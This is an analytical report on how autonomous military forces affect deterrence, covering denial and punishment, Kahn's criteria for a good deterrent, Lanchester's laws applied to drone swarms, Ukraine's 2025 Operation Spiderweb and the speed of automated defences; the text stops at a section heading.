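# Deterrence Trade-offs in Designing and Fielding More-Autonomous Military Forces

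## What does deterrence require of a military force, and what does autonomy change?

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by convincing potential attackers that it would leave them worse off. The idea entered international relations with nuclear weapons, according to an article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation (2020), a Japanese research body. Until recently it concerned only people deterring other people, but armed forces are now becoming more autonomous, meaning that machines do more of the sensing, deciding and acting without a person directing each step.

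Commanders want more-autonomous forces because they react quickly, keep working when an enemy jams their radios, and can be cheap enough to buy in large numbers. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the next steps towards a US command for autonomous warfare, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months before. Speed, resilience and numbers help in a war, but it is harder to establish whether they help prevent one, because deterrence requires a rival to see the threat, believe it, and trust that it won't be carried out if the rival holds back.

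### Denial and punishment

A military force can deter an attack in two main ways. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, for example with air defences that would shoot down most of an incoming bomber force. Defense Priorities (2025), an American think tank, describes this as mobilising an effective defence. Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by threatening retaliation whether or not the attack succeeds, for example with missiles that would destroy the attacker's own bases a day later. According to a diagram by Goychayev and colleagues, reproduced in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the defender must show either that attacks will probably fail or that their consequences will be unacceptably high.

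The reasoning fits in one line. Suppose a rival's leaders put the chance that their attack succeeds at *p* and the value of the prize at *B*. They put the chance that the defender carries out its threat at *q* and the cost to themselves, if it does, at *C*. Holding back is worth *H* to them. They attack if

*pB* − *qC* > *H*

A rival might value a prize at 100 and holding back at 10. It believes an attack has a 60 per cent chance of winning the prize and a 20 per cent chance of bringing a punishment worth −200. Attacking is then worth 60 − 40 = 20, more than holding back, so deterrence fails. A better defence that cuts the chance of success to 40 per cent reduces the value of attacking to zero, and the rival does not attack. Raising the believed chance of punishment to 30 per cent instead has the same effect.

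Every quantity in the sum is the rival's estimate. Even a superb defence won't deter a rival who underrates it, because *p* stays high. The sum also treats a state as one calculating person, which no state is. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's article lists a rational opponent among the requirements of deterrence, but adds that the opponent's rationality may differ from one's own, and that what counts as a sufficient threat varies with strategic culture and context.

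### Capability, credibility and communication

A threat needs enough working aircraft, missiles or troops to carry it out, and the rival must believe that the state making it is willing to use them. Defense Priorities calls a threat credible when the adversary perceives both the capability and the will.

Credibility is hardest to establish in extended deterrence, which means deterring attacks on an ally rather than on oneself. A government has to persuade a rival that it would fight for another country as it would for its own, perhaps at the risk of nuclear retaliation. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the American research institute RAND, observed in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) that an ally will find a credible threat of general war over a minor provocation too dangerous, but won't be able to rely on a threat that isn't credible (passages collected in Wohlstetter, 2010, *Herman Kahn*).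 He proposed limited forces that looked safe enough to use.

Promises are easy to make, so governments look for costly signals, actions that show resolve because a bluffer would be unwilling to take them. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, takes two methods from the political scientist James Fearon. Leaders can tie their hands by staking their political credibility on a response, or they can sink costs, for instance by stationing troops abroad in advance. The United States did the latter in 1961, when it sent an Army brigade to West Berlin. Soviet invaders would have had to fight American soldiers, and everyone involved could see that Washington would then feel bound to respond.

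A signal succeeds only if the other side receives it and interprets it as the sender meant, and the two sides may not even share a concept of deterrence. Sacks points out that American military leaders distinguish deterrence from compellence, which means forcing a rival to do something. Chinese scholars tend to merge the two, and some have written about using limited force to deter. In Sacks's reading, their work does not assess which deterrent acts an adversary might see as escalation. That is a serious gap, because a demonstration strike meant as a warning may look to its target like the start of a war.

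### Assurance and crisis stability

Assurance is the promise, explicit or implied, that a rival who holds back will not be attacked. A threat without assurance gives the rival no reason for restraint, though assurance is easy to overlook because it sounds like the opposite of a threat. In the sum above, assurance keeps *H* high. Suppose the defender has reduced the value of attacking to zero, but the rival then becomes convinced that it will be attacked anyway, so waiting is worth −30. Attacking now looks better to the rival, even though the terms representing the threat have not changed.

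Kahn argued that a force should not make an enemy feel more insecure than necessary, or the enemy's leaders may conclude "better a fearful end than an endless fear". But it should not make them feel too safe either, since deterrence depends on the ability to hurt them. A good deterrent is therefore dangerous to a rival only under one condition, and the rival must be able to tell that the threat really is conditional.

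Crisis stability exists when neither side in a crisis would gain enough from striking first to want to do so. It is absent when, for example, two opposing air forces each keep their aircraft on a few unprotected bases. Whichever strikes first would destroy the other on the ground, and each knows that the other knows this. Kahn called the result the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", and thought that under such conditions a minor incident could start a war that neither government wanted.

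The classic remedy is survivability, the ability of a force to keep working under attack, jamming or loss of its commanders. For nuclear forces, this chiefly means a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. The strategist Thomas Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) for forces that could survive an attack and so would not have to be launched at the first warning. Autonomy can make a force more survivable. An enemy gains less by destroying a headquarters if the dispersed machines under its command can keep working without it. Whether military usefulness conflicts with deterrence therefore depends on the particular design choice, and some choices serve both.

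### Two kinds of unwanted escalation

Accidental escalation occurs when an event nobody intended, such as a malfunction, makes a conflict grow. This could happen if an air-defence system in automatic mode mistook an airliner for an attacker and shot it down.

Inadvertent escalation happens when a conflict grows because one side sees the other's deliberate act as more serious than it was meant to be. Kahn (1960), in *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards*, quotes a complaint that the Soviet delegate Arkady Sobolev made to the United Nations Security Council in April 1958. American bombers had been taking off in response to radar alarms and turning back once the alarms proved false. Their commanders regarded this as a precaution, but Sobolev said that if Soviet bombers did the same, the two fleets would meet over the Arctic and each would conclude that a real attack was under way.

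The remedies differ. Testing and better engineering reduce the number of accidents. They do nothing about Sobolev's bombers, which were working exactly as intended.

Analysts disagree about how serious these dangers are. The MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that provocative incidents can worsen a crisis, but that history provides few examples of wars that broke out without policymakers' authorisation. Kahn ranked accident as the most likely of five routes to nuclear war, but only because he thought the other four were even less likely. He doubted that the yearly chance was above 1 in 10, and regarded even 1 in 100 as unsatisfactory. (At 1 in 100 a year, the chance of at least one such war in fifty years is about 40 per cent.) The historical record favours the sceptical view, but it comes overwhelmingly from forces in which a person had to fire the weapon.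 It is reassuring only to the extent that leaders keep the same ability to stop.

### What makes a force more autonomous

The usual terms describe the person's role. With a person *in the loop*, someone must approve each engagement. With a person *on the loop*, the machine acts by itself, but someone can stop it. With people *out of the loop*, no one approves or stops the machine's actions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the American definitions, which come from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 and depend on the operator's role rather than the technology's sophistication. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous, with a person in the loop, because an operator chose the target before launch, even though the missile then guides itself there. Once activated, a fully autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

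Governments have not agreed on an international definition of autonomous weapons, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds the term's meaning still in dispute as the Pentagon pushes AI into its arsenal. The exact definition matters less for deterrence than one might think, because the degree of human control is often a setting. A warship's crew can run the same missile defence under supervision in the morning and on full automatic in the afternoon, and a rival watching from a distance would see no difference.

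The loop also leaves out whether a system has a physical body and how fast it decides. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak, Button and colleagues at RAND, adds both in a grid. As the Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes it, the grid separates "autonomy at rest", which exists only as software, from "autonomy in motion", which has a physical body. It also separates systems that decide at machine speed from those that decide slowly enough for people to take part.

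| | Decides at machine speed | Decides slowly enough for people to take part |
|---|---|---|
| **Software only** | Automatic defence against cyber or electronic attack | Decision aid that combines sensor reports into one picture for a commander |
| **Physical** | Missile defence, such as the Aegis system on warships | Loitering munition, which circles an area looking for a target to strike |

Missile defence systems act physically and must act fast, because an incoming missile may leave no time for discussion. People tend to be out of the loop, though designers can keep someone on the loop with the power to intervene. The escalation risk is lower than the speed suggests, since the system fires at incoming missiles. A loitering munition is slower, which leaves time for a person to approve the strike, but it is an offensive weapon. A decision aid fires nothing and always has a person in the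 loop. However, a commander who cannot follow the grounds for its recommendation may have little choice but to accept it.

Faster systems generally carry more risk of escalation than slower ones, and physical systems more than software. The article adds large exceptions to both rules. For example, an automatic cyber counterattack is only software but could still widen a war. The grid shows where there is time for human control, but having time does not guarantee that anyone will exercise it. The Congressional Research Service notes that autonomous weapons are expected to let forces operate where an enemy has degraded or cut communications. A loitering munition in that situation may have several minutes to spare but no way to contact a human operator.

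### What changes for deterrence

Autonomy affects deterrence partly by changing the attacker's calculation. Large numbers of machines that fight on without their headquarters should lower *p*, and so strengthen denial. Autonomy could raise or lower *q*, the believed chance that the defender acts. Sacks suggests that openly switching a weapon to autonomous operation can show determination, because it takes the decision away from humans who might hesitate. He also expects forces without crews to lower the political barriers to military action. That makes it easier to carry out a threat, but also to start a fight, which is bad for assurance.

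Autonomy also affects whether a rival can form an estimate at all. Sacks writes that uncertainty during the Cold War came from human psychology and third parties. Now it also comes from code, because engineers often cannot trace how a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, reached a decision. This lowers predictability, which is how well someone can foresee what a system will do. A system may be more predictable to its commanders than to a rival, because an owner who has tested a drone for years knows things about it that foreign intelligence services do not. Transparency is how much a rival can learn about what a system can do and the rules under which it acts.

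Machines also have to receive signals. Much of crisis diplomacy consists of subtle ones, such as a ship that turns back or a squadron that stays on the ground. Wong and colleagues at RAND judge that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. Their study, which they call exploratory, draws partly on a single war game, so the judgement is best taken as a well-reasoned warning. If it is right, it matters a great deal that commanders can direct, limit, stop or recall a system after releasing it. This controllability lets a person who understands a signal act on it.

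### Kahn's list

In *On Thermonuclear War*, and in almost identical words in his essay of the same year, Kahn wrote that a good deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident-prone and controllable. By "inexorable" he meant that the enemy could not destroy it beforehand, and that neither mercy nor counter-threats would stop it. By "persuasive" he meant that even simple-minded people could understand what it would do.

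To show that the requirements on his list can conflict, Kahn imagined a Doomsday Machine, a buried device wired to a computer that would destroy the earth if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. It does better than any real weapon on the first five requirements but fails the sixth. Kahn even thought it less prone to accident than the missile and bomber forces of his day, because it was so simple, though still not safe enough to accept. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014) keeps the book's wording that a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". The defect is built in, because the machine is inexorable only if no one can change their mind and stop it.

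The other properties also conflict, though less sharply. A more frightening force is harder to combine with assurance. Kahn wanted a deterrent to be cheap, but a cheap force is a weaker signal because a bluffer can afford it too. Safety against accident competes with readiness. Kahn reported asking people to choose between a system that no attack could disable but that carried a 1 per cent risk of accidental war, and one that a clever attack could defeat but that was secure against accident. Most chose the second, giving up some deterrence for control. Kahn was writing about nuclear war, where a single failure may be catastrophic. A failure in a squadron of armed drones usually has lower stakes, so a planner might reasonably accept more risk in exchange for speed or numbers.

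The table lists the choices in which designers and commanders of more-autonomous forces face these conflicts. An attritable system is a machine cheap enough that its owner can afford to lose it. Lost-link behaviour is what designers have programmed a machine to do when it loses contact with its operators. The first row touches on the old military question of quantity versus quality. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, by Burdette and colleagues at RAND, includes this question among the competitions that AI may alter. The right-hand column lists possible drawbacks, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

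| Design choice | Military gain | Possible cost to deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Buy many attritable systems instead of a few expensive ones | The force can absorb losses and go on fighting, which strengthens denial | Machines that are cheap to lose are tempting to use first, and sending them proves little about resolve |
| Let the force react at machine speed | It can meet missiles and cyberattacks that outpace people | Leaders have less time to catch an error or show restraint, so inadvertent escalation becomes more likely |
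| Replace crews with machines | Fewer of the owner's people die | A rival may think it safer to destroy a machine than to kill a crew |
| Choose lost-link behaviour that continues the mission | Jamming no longer stops the force | Commanders cannot recall it, even after a ceasefire |
| Let behaviour adapt instead of following fixed rules | The enemy finds it harder to anticipate and exploit | A rival cannot tell which acts will trigger a response, or trust that restraint will avoid one |
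| Keep capabilities and rules of action secret | The enemy has less to build countermeasures against | A hidden capability cannot frighten anyone, and a rival may mistake a defensive system for an offensive one |
| Make retaliation automatic | The threat survives the death or hesitation of leaders | A false alarm can set off the retaliation with nobody able to stop it |

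## Do large numbers of expendable machines prevent attacks or make them more tempting?

A defender who buys many attritable systems instead of a few expensive ones gives an attacker more to destroy. Suppose an air force keeps 20 advanced aircraft at two bases. A rival with 100 accurate missiles can aim five at each aircraft and expect to destroy nearly all of them. If the defender instead has 400 armed drones in separate hiding places, the rival has to find the drones first and can destroy at most 100 of them, leaving at least 300 to fight a later attack.

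Losses are also easier to replace, because training a new pilot takes years, while drones can be replaced as fast as factories can build them. Autonomous aircraft don't need ejection seats or life support. In their study of four competitions in future warfare, Burdette and colleagues at RAND suggest treating such aircraft more like missiles, storing them for years and testing them occasionally, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*.

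Some analysts expect these savings to matter for deterrence. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, argue that large quantities of attritable machines could let the United States deter or defeat a major power with larger forces. Each machine would cost orders of magnitude less than today's specialised military equipment and still be good enough for its part of the mission. But they also list obstacles in almost everything the Pentagon does, including doctrine, training and culture. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, claims an AI arsenal could prevent a third world war. It says whether the American military can bring about such a transformation soon is "another question entirely", especially for physical machines. Drones that have been budgeted for but not built won't lower a rival's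 estimate of its chances by much.

### Lanchester's square law

Analysts often estimate how many cheap machines it takes to match a good one with the square law, which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised during the First World War with aerial combat in mind. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives it in a few lines. Suppose red has *R* cheap aircraft and green has *G* better ones. Each red aircraft destroys *r* green ones per hour, and each green aircraft destroys *g* red ones. The two forces then shrink at the rates

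d*R*/d*t* = −*gG*  and  d*G*/d*t* = −*rR*

The sign of *rR*² − *gG*² determines who will win. The quantity's rate of change is 2*rR*(−*gG*) − 2*gG*(−*rR*), which is zero, so it stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive, *R* can never reach zero, and red wins. Each side's fighting strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers.

A force with twice as many aircraft fires twice as many shots. It also spreads the enemy's shots over twice as many targets, so each aircraft lasts longer.

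If green has 100 aircraft, each four times as effective as a red one, its strength is 4 × 100² = 40,000. Red can match it with 200 aircraft, because 200² is also 40,000, so doubling the numbers offsets a fourfold advantage in quality. The two forces would then destroy each other completely. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) therefore corrects the usual statement of the law by specifying that the smaller army must be *more than* four times as effective to hold off one twice its size. With 250 aircraft, red has a strength of 62,500, which exceeds green's by 22,500, so it wins with 150 aircraft left, the square root of the difference.

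### When numbers count for less

The square law holds only under certain conditions. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) lists the main ones: the two forces are exposed to each other, every unit can aim directly at the enemy, and neither side receives reinforcements. MacKay adds that all units must be fighting at once. The following table shows how red's 250 cheap aircraft fare against green's 100 good ones when some of these conditions change.

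| How the battle goes | Result |
|---|---|
| All aircraft fight at once with aimed fire | Red wins with 150 left |
| Red arrives in two waves of 125 | Green wins with about 47 left |
| Strength rises only in proportion to numbers | Green wins with about 38 left |

In the second row, green meets each wave with all the forces it has. A swarm could face the same problem if jamming splits it up, or if its machines fly at different speeds and arrive at different times.

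The third row follows Lanchester's linear law, in which fighting strength is quality times numbers. It applies when gunners shell an area without seeing their targets, because a denser crowd of targets then suffers more hits. As *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) points out, a modest increase in numbers no longer makes up for poor quality. Red would need more than 400 aircraft to win. MacKay suggests that something similar can happen even with aimed fire when a few very good units face a huge number of poor ones. The good units find targets everywhere, while most of the poor ones never get a shot. A swarm of cheap drones might face much the same problem against advanced fighters.

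Historical evidence doesn't settle which law to use. MacKay reports that the square law fits battles such as Kursk, the German-Soviet tank battle of 1943, rather poorly, though he thinks this is to be expected because it is hard to collect good data in a chaotic mass fight. Researchers have also estimated the exponent from battle data, but the results vary enormously from battle to battle. Hartley's analysis of a range of battles, which MacKay cites, implies an exponent of about 0.7, rather than the square law's 2. With that exponent, offsetting a fourfold advantage in quality would take about seven times the numbers, compared with twice under the square law.

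Computer simulations give another reason for caution. *A Metamodel for Describing the Outcomes of the Mana Cellular Automaton Combat Model* compares Lanchester's predictions with battles in MANA, a simulation in which individual units move and fight on a grid. Outnumbering the enemy did not improve a side's ratio of kills to losses as much as Lanchester's theory predicts.

However, the square law understates the value of attritable systems in one respect. It leaves out reinforcements, so it doesn't count the benefit of replacing losses during a war, which is half the case for these systems. That benefit goes to the side with working factories, which the enemy can attack.

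### What the RAND study concludes about quantity and quality

Burdette and colleagues at RAND use the square law to argue that AI favours quantity. According to ScienceBlog, their historical example is the Me 262, a German jet fighter of the Second World War that was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. Under the square law, three Mustangs for every jet would have cancelled that advantage. The researchers suspect that a ninefold advantage is about the best any side can hope for against a sophisticated opponent. They imagine 300 autonomous fighters, each nine times as lethal as a simpler drone, against 950 of those drones. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

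A side could always rely on greater numbers, but it usually had to spend more overall. The study estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter resembling the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie, so three of the robotic fighters would cost about 64 per cent as much as one J-20. If the J-20 had a nine-to-one advantage, the side with the robotic fighters would win the battle through numbers and also spend less.

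This saving depends heavily on the square law. Under the linear law, it takes nine robotic fighters to offset a nine-to-one advantage, and they would cost almost twice as much as the J-20. Since the evidence for the square law is weak, the RAND result is better read as showing what cheap machines could achieve if commanders can get them all into the fight together. Burdette and colleagues advise using AI for "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience" rather than relying on numbers alone. (Under mission command, senior officers set the objectives and local units decide how to reach them.) They also urge the Pentagon to accept some drone losses and to resist loading every robot with expensive features.

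The square law also applies equally to defenders and aggressors. *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that Russia sent 472 drones against Ukraine in a single night in 2025. If two rivals both double their forces, the ratio between them stays the same, and neither becomes better able to deny the other a successful attack.

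The law also magnifies the rewards of surprise. Suppose two sides have 200 identical aircraft each, and one destroys 40 of the other's on the ground before the battle starts. The attacker then has a strength of 200² against 160², and wins with 120 aircraft left. Losing a fifth of its force at the start turns an even match into a lopsided defeat for the victim. Expendable machines scattered in hiding places are harder to destroy in a surprise strike, but they may also be very good at carrying one out.

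### The argument that swarms invite surprise attacks

Altmann and Sauer (2017) make the best-known version of this argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. They expect autonomous weapons to strengthen the incentive for planned attacks, including surprise attacks, for three reasons. Attacking without crews carries less political risk at home, especially in democracies. The machines can be cheap and disposable. And a swarm is hard to stop because it can attack from many directions at once and continue after losing some of its members.

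Altmann and Sauer accept that none of this is radically new by itself, and that people aren't necessarily more likely to use a weapon because it is cheap. Their claim about the combination rests mainly on swarms that a defender can't reliably stop. They had a real example in Perdix, a small American drone that two F/A-18 fighters had released at 0.6 times the speed of sound. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated 103 of them flying together.

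A drone this size carries a few hundred grams at most. It can't destroy a missile silo, but Altmann and Sauer point out that it could damage antennas, sensors and air intakes, or kill political and military leaders. They expect a nuclear-armed state to become more distrustful simply from knowing that a rival could now attack its nuclear forces with drones, even if the rival has no confidence that the attack would disarm it and no wish to try.

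Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, works out how the attack might go. He describes four uses of swarms:

- Drones search for mobile missile launchers and the communications that support them, and then track them.
- Swarming techniques help missiles and other existing delivery systems to find their targets and get past missile defences.
- Armed or jamming drones disable air defences and early-warning systems, which clears the way for a larger attack. (Johnson notes that swarms could also protect a country, by intercepting incoming missiles or acting as decoys.)
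- Drones in the air, on the surface and under water hunt submarines, including those that carry nuclear missiles.

Johnson's main worry is a weaker nuclear state that sees its forces becoming vulnerable and feels pressure to use them before it loses them.

Destroying every launcher in a nuclear arsenal is harder than it may seem. Even with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, an attacker has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all, and a single surviving missile could destroy a city. Cheap drones help with part of this problem because an attacker can send several at each launcher. If one drone has an even chance of disabling a launcher, seven drones that succeed or fail independently have a better than 99 per cent chance. But this works only if the attacker knows where the launcher is, since extra drones make up for inaccuracy much more easily than for not knowing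 a target's location.

Submarines are the hardest to find, and Johnson reports sharp disagreement about whether swarms will change that. Sceptics say that drones' sensors are unlikely to detect a deeply submerged submarine reliably, that batteries limit their range, and that the ocean is too large to search. But British Rear Admiral John Gower argues that spreading sensors fairly evenly might allow a workable search without covering the whole ocean. Drones could also wait in the narrow waters near a submarine's home port, though those with the range to follow it out to sea are currently too slow.

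The RAND study partly supports the sceptics. According to ScienceBlog, Burdette and colleagues expect AI to help hide forces as well as find them, for instance by coordinating decoys and false radio traffic, or by moving units while no satellite is overhead. Even with more computing power, it may not be possible to combine many sensors' reports into one picture in time. If they are right, the forces most important to a second strike will stay hard to find, but a government that believed otherwise could still panic.

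### Ukraine's strike on Russian bomber bases

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine tried something close to what Altmann and Sauer had imagined, though in a war that was under way. Its security service had smuggled 117 small drones into Russia, according to Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?*, and sent them against five air bases. According to Ukraine's account, reported by the defence-intelligence publisher Janes, agents hid the drones under the roofs of wooden cabins, loaded the cabins onto trucks, and opened the roofs when the trucks were in position. The operation, which Ukraine called Spiderweb, took more than 18 months to plan.

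Four bases suffered damage. The fifth, Ukrainka, is in the far east of Russia. Meduza's *Untangling Operation Spiderweb* (2025) mentions reports that a truck carrying drones towards it caught fire.

Ukraine first said it had destroyed 41 aircraft and valued the damage at more than $7 billion, but later counts are lower. Two American officials told Reuters that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed 10 or 11, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed*. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, estimates that Russia lost the use of 12 to 14 strategic bombers, at least temporarily, or up to 15 per cent of the fleet. Based on Janes' earlier count of 129 bombers that could carry cruise missiles, the share would be 9 to 11 per cent. The losses were mostly old Tu-95s and Tu-22M3s. Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic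 Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* finds no evidence in satellite images or video that Ukraine destroyed any Tu-160s, Russia's only type of heavy nuclear bomber besides the Tu-95.

The strike confirms part of the surprise-attack argument, because small, cheap drones destroyed nuclear-capable aircraft thousands of kilometres from the front. American University's *Ukraine's Operation Spider Web Upended Traditional Rules of War* (2025) concludes that the strike undermined the old idea that rear areas are safe, and that the same method could work against missile depots and weapons factories. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told Meduza that Ukraine did not need exceptional intelligence. The bombers were standing in the open at well-known bases, so Ukraine only had to strike them, which is easier than finding hidden targets.

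Ukraine's drone attack is much weaker evidence that drones could disarm a nuclear power. After a year and a half of preparation and with complete surprise, Ukraine put perhaps a tenth of Russia's long-range bombers out of action. It did not target Russia's land-based missiles and submarines, which carry most of the country's long-range warheads.

The strike is also better evidence about cheap, concealed drones than about autonomous ones. Stanford FSI's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* recounts that Ukrainian operatives launched the drones remotely over Russia's own mobile phone network. Fully autonomous drones would not need a pilot for each machine or the network, which a government can shut down. A larger strike would therefore be easier to run, but the attacker would still have to get the trucks across the border.

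Analysts disagree about what the aftermath means for escalation. A nuclear strategist writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, takes it as proof that people exaggerate the risk of nuclear escalation over conventional attacks. Russia lost nuclear bombers and did not use a nuclear weapon. But two things made restraint easier. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had no reason to fear that the drones were the start of a nuclear attack. Russia had also been using the same bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities, which gave Ukraine an obvious motive other than disarming Russia. Moscow would see the same strike very differently if the United States carried it out during a crisis.

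Longer-term effects are harder to see. Trench Art's *Ukraine's Smuggled Drone Raid May Have Knocked Out an 8th Tu-95 Bomber* reports that Russia moved its surviving bombers to the major bases farthest from Ukraine, where 40 Tu-95s were again standing in the open by mid-July. Starchak (2025) warns that, with arms control no longer functioning, it is uncertain how Russia's nuclear forces will develop. They could become more stable if Moscow relies more on missiles it can hide, but would become less stable if it decides to launch sooner on warning.

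### Do robots lure states to war?

Ukraine struck in the middle of a war, so its attack can't show whether cheap machines tempt a government to start one. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a 2023 doctoral dissertation that RAND published in July 2026, addresses that question with a game-theoretic model of two major powers in a confrontation over a third country. In the model, each side chooses its best action given what the other is likely to do.

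The dissertation finds that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving an aggressor's chances of success, reducing the economic costs of war, or increasing the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is certain, and each would only slightly increase the incentive for America's competitors to use force against a third country.

Marginal effects can still add up. In the sum from the previous section, better defences had reduced the value of attacking to zero, against 10 for holding back. Now suppose that robots raise the chance of success from 40 to 45 per cent, cut the cost of the response from 200 to 175, and raise the value of the prize from 100 to 110, while the chance of a response stays at 20 per cent. (The figures are invented, and the dissertation's model is more elaborate.)

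| What changes | Value of attacking | Does the rival attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| Better chance of success only | 5 | No |
| Lower cost only | 5 | No |
| Greater benefit only | 4 | No |
| All three | 14.5 | Yes |

The dissertation advises the United States to improve its own prospects of success in war and to lower the costs of mobilisation, which means getting forces ready and into position. It recommends these over lowering the costs of fighting, because they make the commitment to defend the third country more credible. It does not conclude that the United States should avoid the technology. A stock of drones already in the region, ready to use within hours, makes it more believable that help would arrive. But a mobilisation that costs little is also a weaker signal of resolve. Even so, whether a force can arrive in time probably matters more to a small country close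 to a powerful neighbour than how impressive the force is.

The author also surveyed Russians about a hypothetical military intervention. Robotic technology made no significant difference to their support, and moral arguments had the most influence. This is some evidence against the idea that removing soldiers from danger makes the public more willing to go to war, but it doesn't directly test Altmann and Sauer's version, which applies especially to democracies. A survey can also miss a small effect, and Russian leaders may care about the losses in a war whatever the public thinks.

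### Why the effect depends on the application

Kallenborn argues in *Swords and Shields* that designers can add autonomy to almost any military machine, so whether it favours attack or defence overall depends on which uses turn out to matter most. Arguments about drones often overlook this variety and treat them as a single kind of weapon. A swarm may overwhelm air defences and open the way for bombers, but autonomy also improves those defences. Even a defensive weapon can help an aggressor, for example by protecting an invading army from counterattack.

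Kallenborn finds reasons to think that uncrewed machines could favour either side. War without crews may be easier to start, which helps the attacker. But a defender's machines can be cheaper, because they don't have to travel and their designers know the ground in advance. Unreliability probably also hurts the attacker more, since the defender has more control over the surroundings and can arrange them to confuse the attacker's machines. Russia's Uran-9 robotic combat vehicle struggled in Syria to spot enemies more than about two kilometres away, and its sensors and weapons were useless while it was moving. Those faults would matter less in a defender's machine guarding a road.

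Two works from October 2026 show that the question remains open. Dougherty (2026), in *Achieving Breakthrough*, compares the problem of manoeuvring against masses of robots with 1914, when armies designed to move were digging trenches within months. If the comparison holds, such masses would strengthen deterrence by denial. Jensen (2026), in *The Art of Swarming*, agrees that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made concentrating forces deadly, but argues that drone swarms can restore the offensive if commanders have a clear concept for using them. The places he considers for American swarms include Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, and Russian planners may find that choice more alarming than any particular drone.

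If the effect of large numbers depends mainly on how the machines are used, a defender can try to buy types that are of little use for attack. Sea mines and fixed air-defence launchers fit Kallenborn's description, and a rival can see that they stay in place. Short range reassures a rival less than it used to, because Ukraine has used trucks to carry short-range drones to bases thousands of kilometres away.

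A nuclear power can also make the attack less tempting by protecting the target. Small drones carry small explosives, so a solid shelter should defeat many of them. Moving a bomber to a more distant open runway does little against drones that arrive by road. Shelters threaten nobody, so they improve survivability without reducing assurance.

Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement among the leading military powers to limit swarms and keep autonomous weapons away from certain targets, such as nuclear weapons. They think states would reject it because they would lose too much military capability, and they favour a complete ban on autonomous weapons instead. A narrower understanding about targets may be easier to reach. Podvig told Meduza that after Ukrainian drones attacked Russian early-warning radars in May 2024, the United States "probably hinted to Ukraine" that it should be careful with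 certain targets.

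## How fast should a force be allowed to react?

A swarm of drones can attack from many directions at once, which may leave the defender only a few seconds to deal with each one. This is one of the strongest reasons for letting a force act faster than people can follow. But software that can shoot down a missile within seconds can also launch one in retaliation just as quickly, so commanders have to decide which actions should be that fast.

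### Where people are too slow

US Navy ships carry a weapon called the Phalanx as a last defence against anti-ship missiles. Leys (2018) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* that waiting for a crew member's approval could be fatal to the ship, so the crew can set the Phalanx to find and engage incoming missiles by itself.

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 30 kilometres away, flying at six times the speed of sound, or about 2 kilometres per second. It will arrive in 15 seconds. Each attempt to shoot it down takes 5 seconds and has a 60 per cent chance of success. An automatic defence has time for three attempts, so the missile gets through only 6 per cent of the time. If the crew spend 10 seconds checking the radar and approving the shot, they have time for one attempt, and the missile gets through 40 per cent of the time. With these invented figures,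 machine speed sharply reduces *p*, the attacker's chance of success, which is how it supports deterrence by denial.

Swarms create a similar problem because there are so many drones to shoot at. An officer who needs 5 seconds to approve each shot would take five minutes to approve one shot at each of 60 drones. In electronic warfare, which includes jamming radios and deceiving radars, an attack can take effect before anyone notices it. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate authority to machines only for "things that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber and electronic warfare, according to Altmann and Sauer.

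Fast defences can also make a crisis more stable. If a ship can protect itself after an attack has begun, its captain has less reason to fire first at an aircraft that may only be passing.

Fast reactions may leave nobody time to catch a mistake. Leys discusses the American Patriot air-defence system, which fired on friendly forces during the Iraq War. Its operators had learned to trust the software in situations that demanded superhuman reactions. A person supervising such a system "on the loop" has the authority to stop it, but that authority is of little use if the engagement ends before they can react.

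### Why speed may reward striking first

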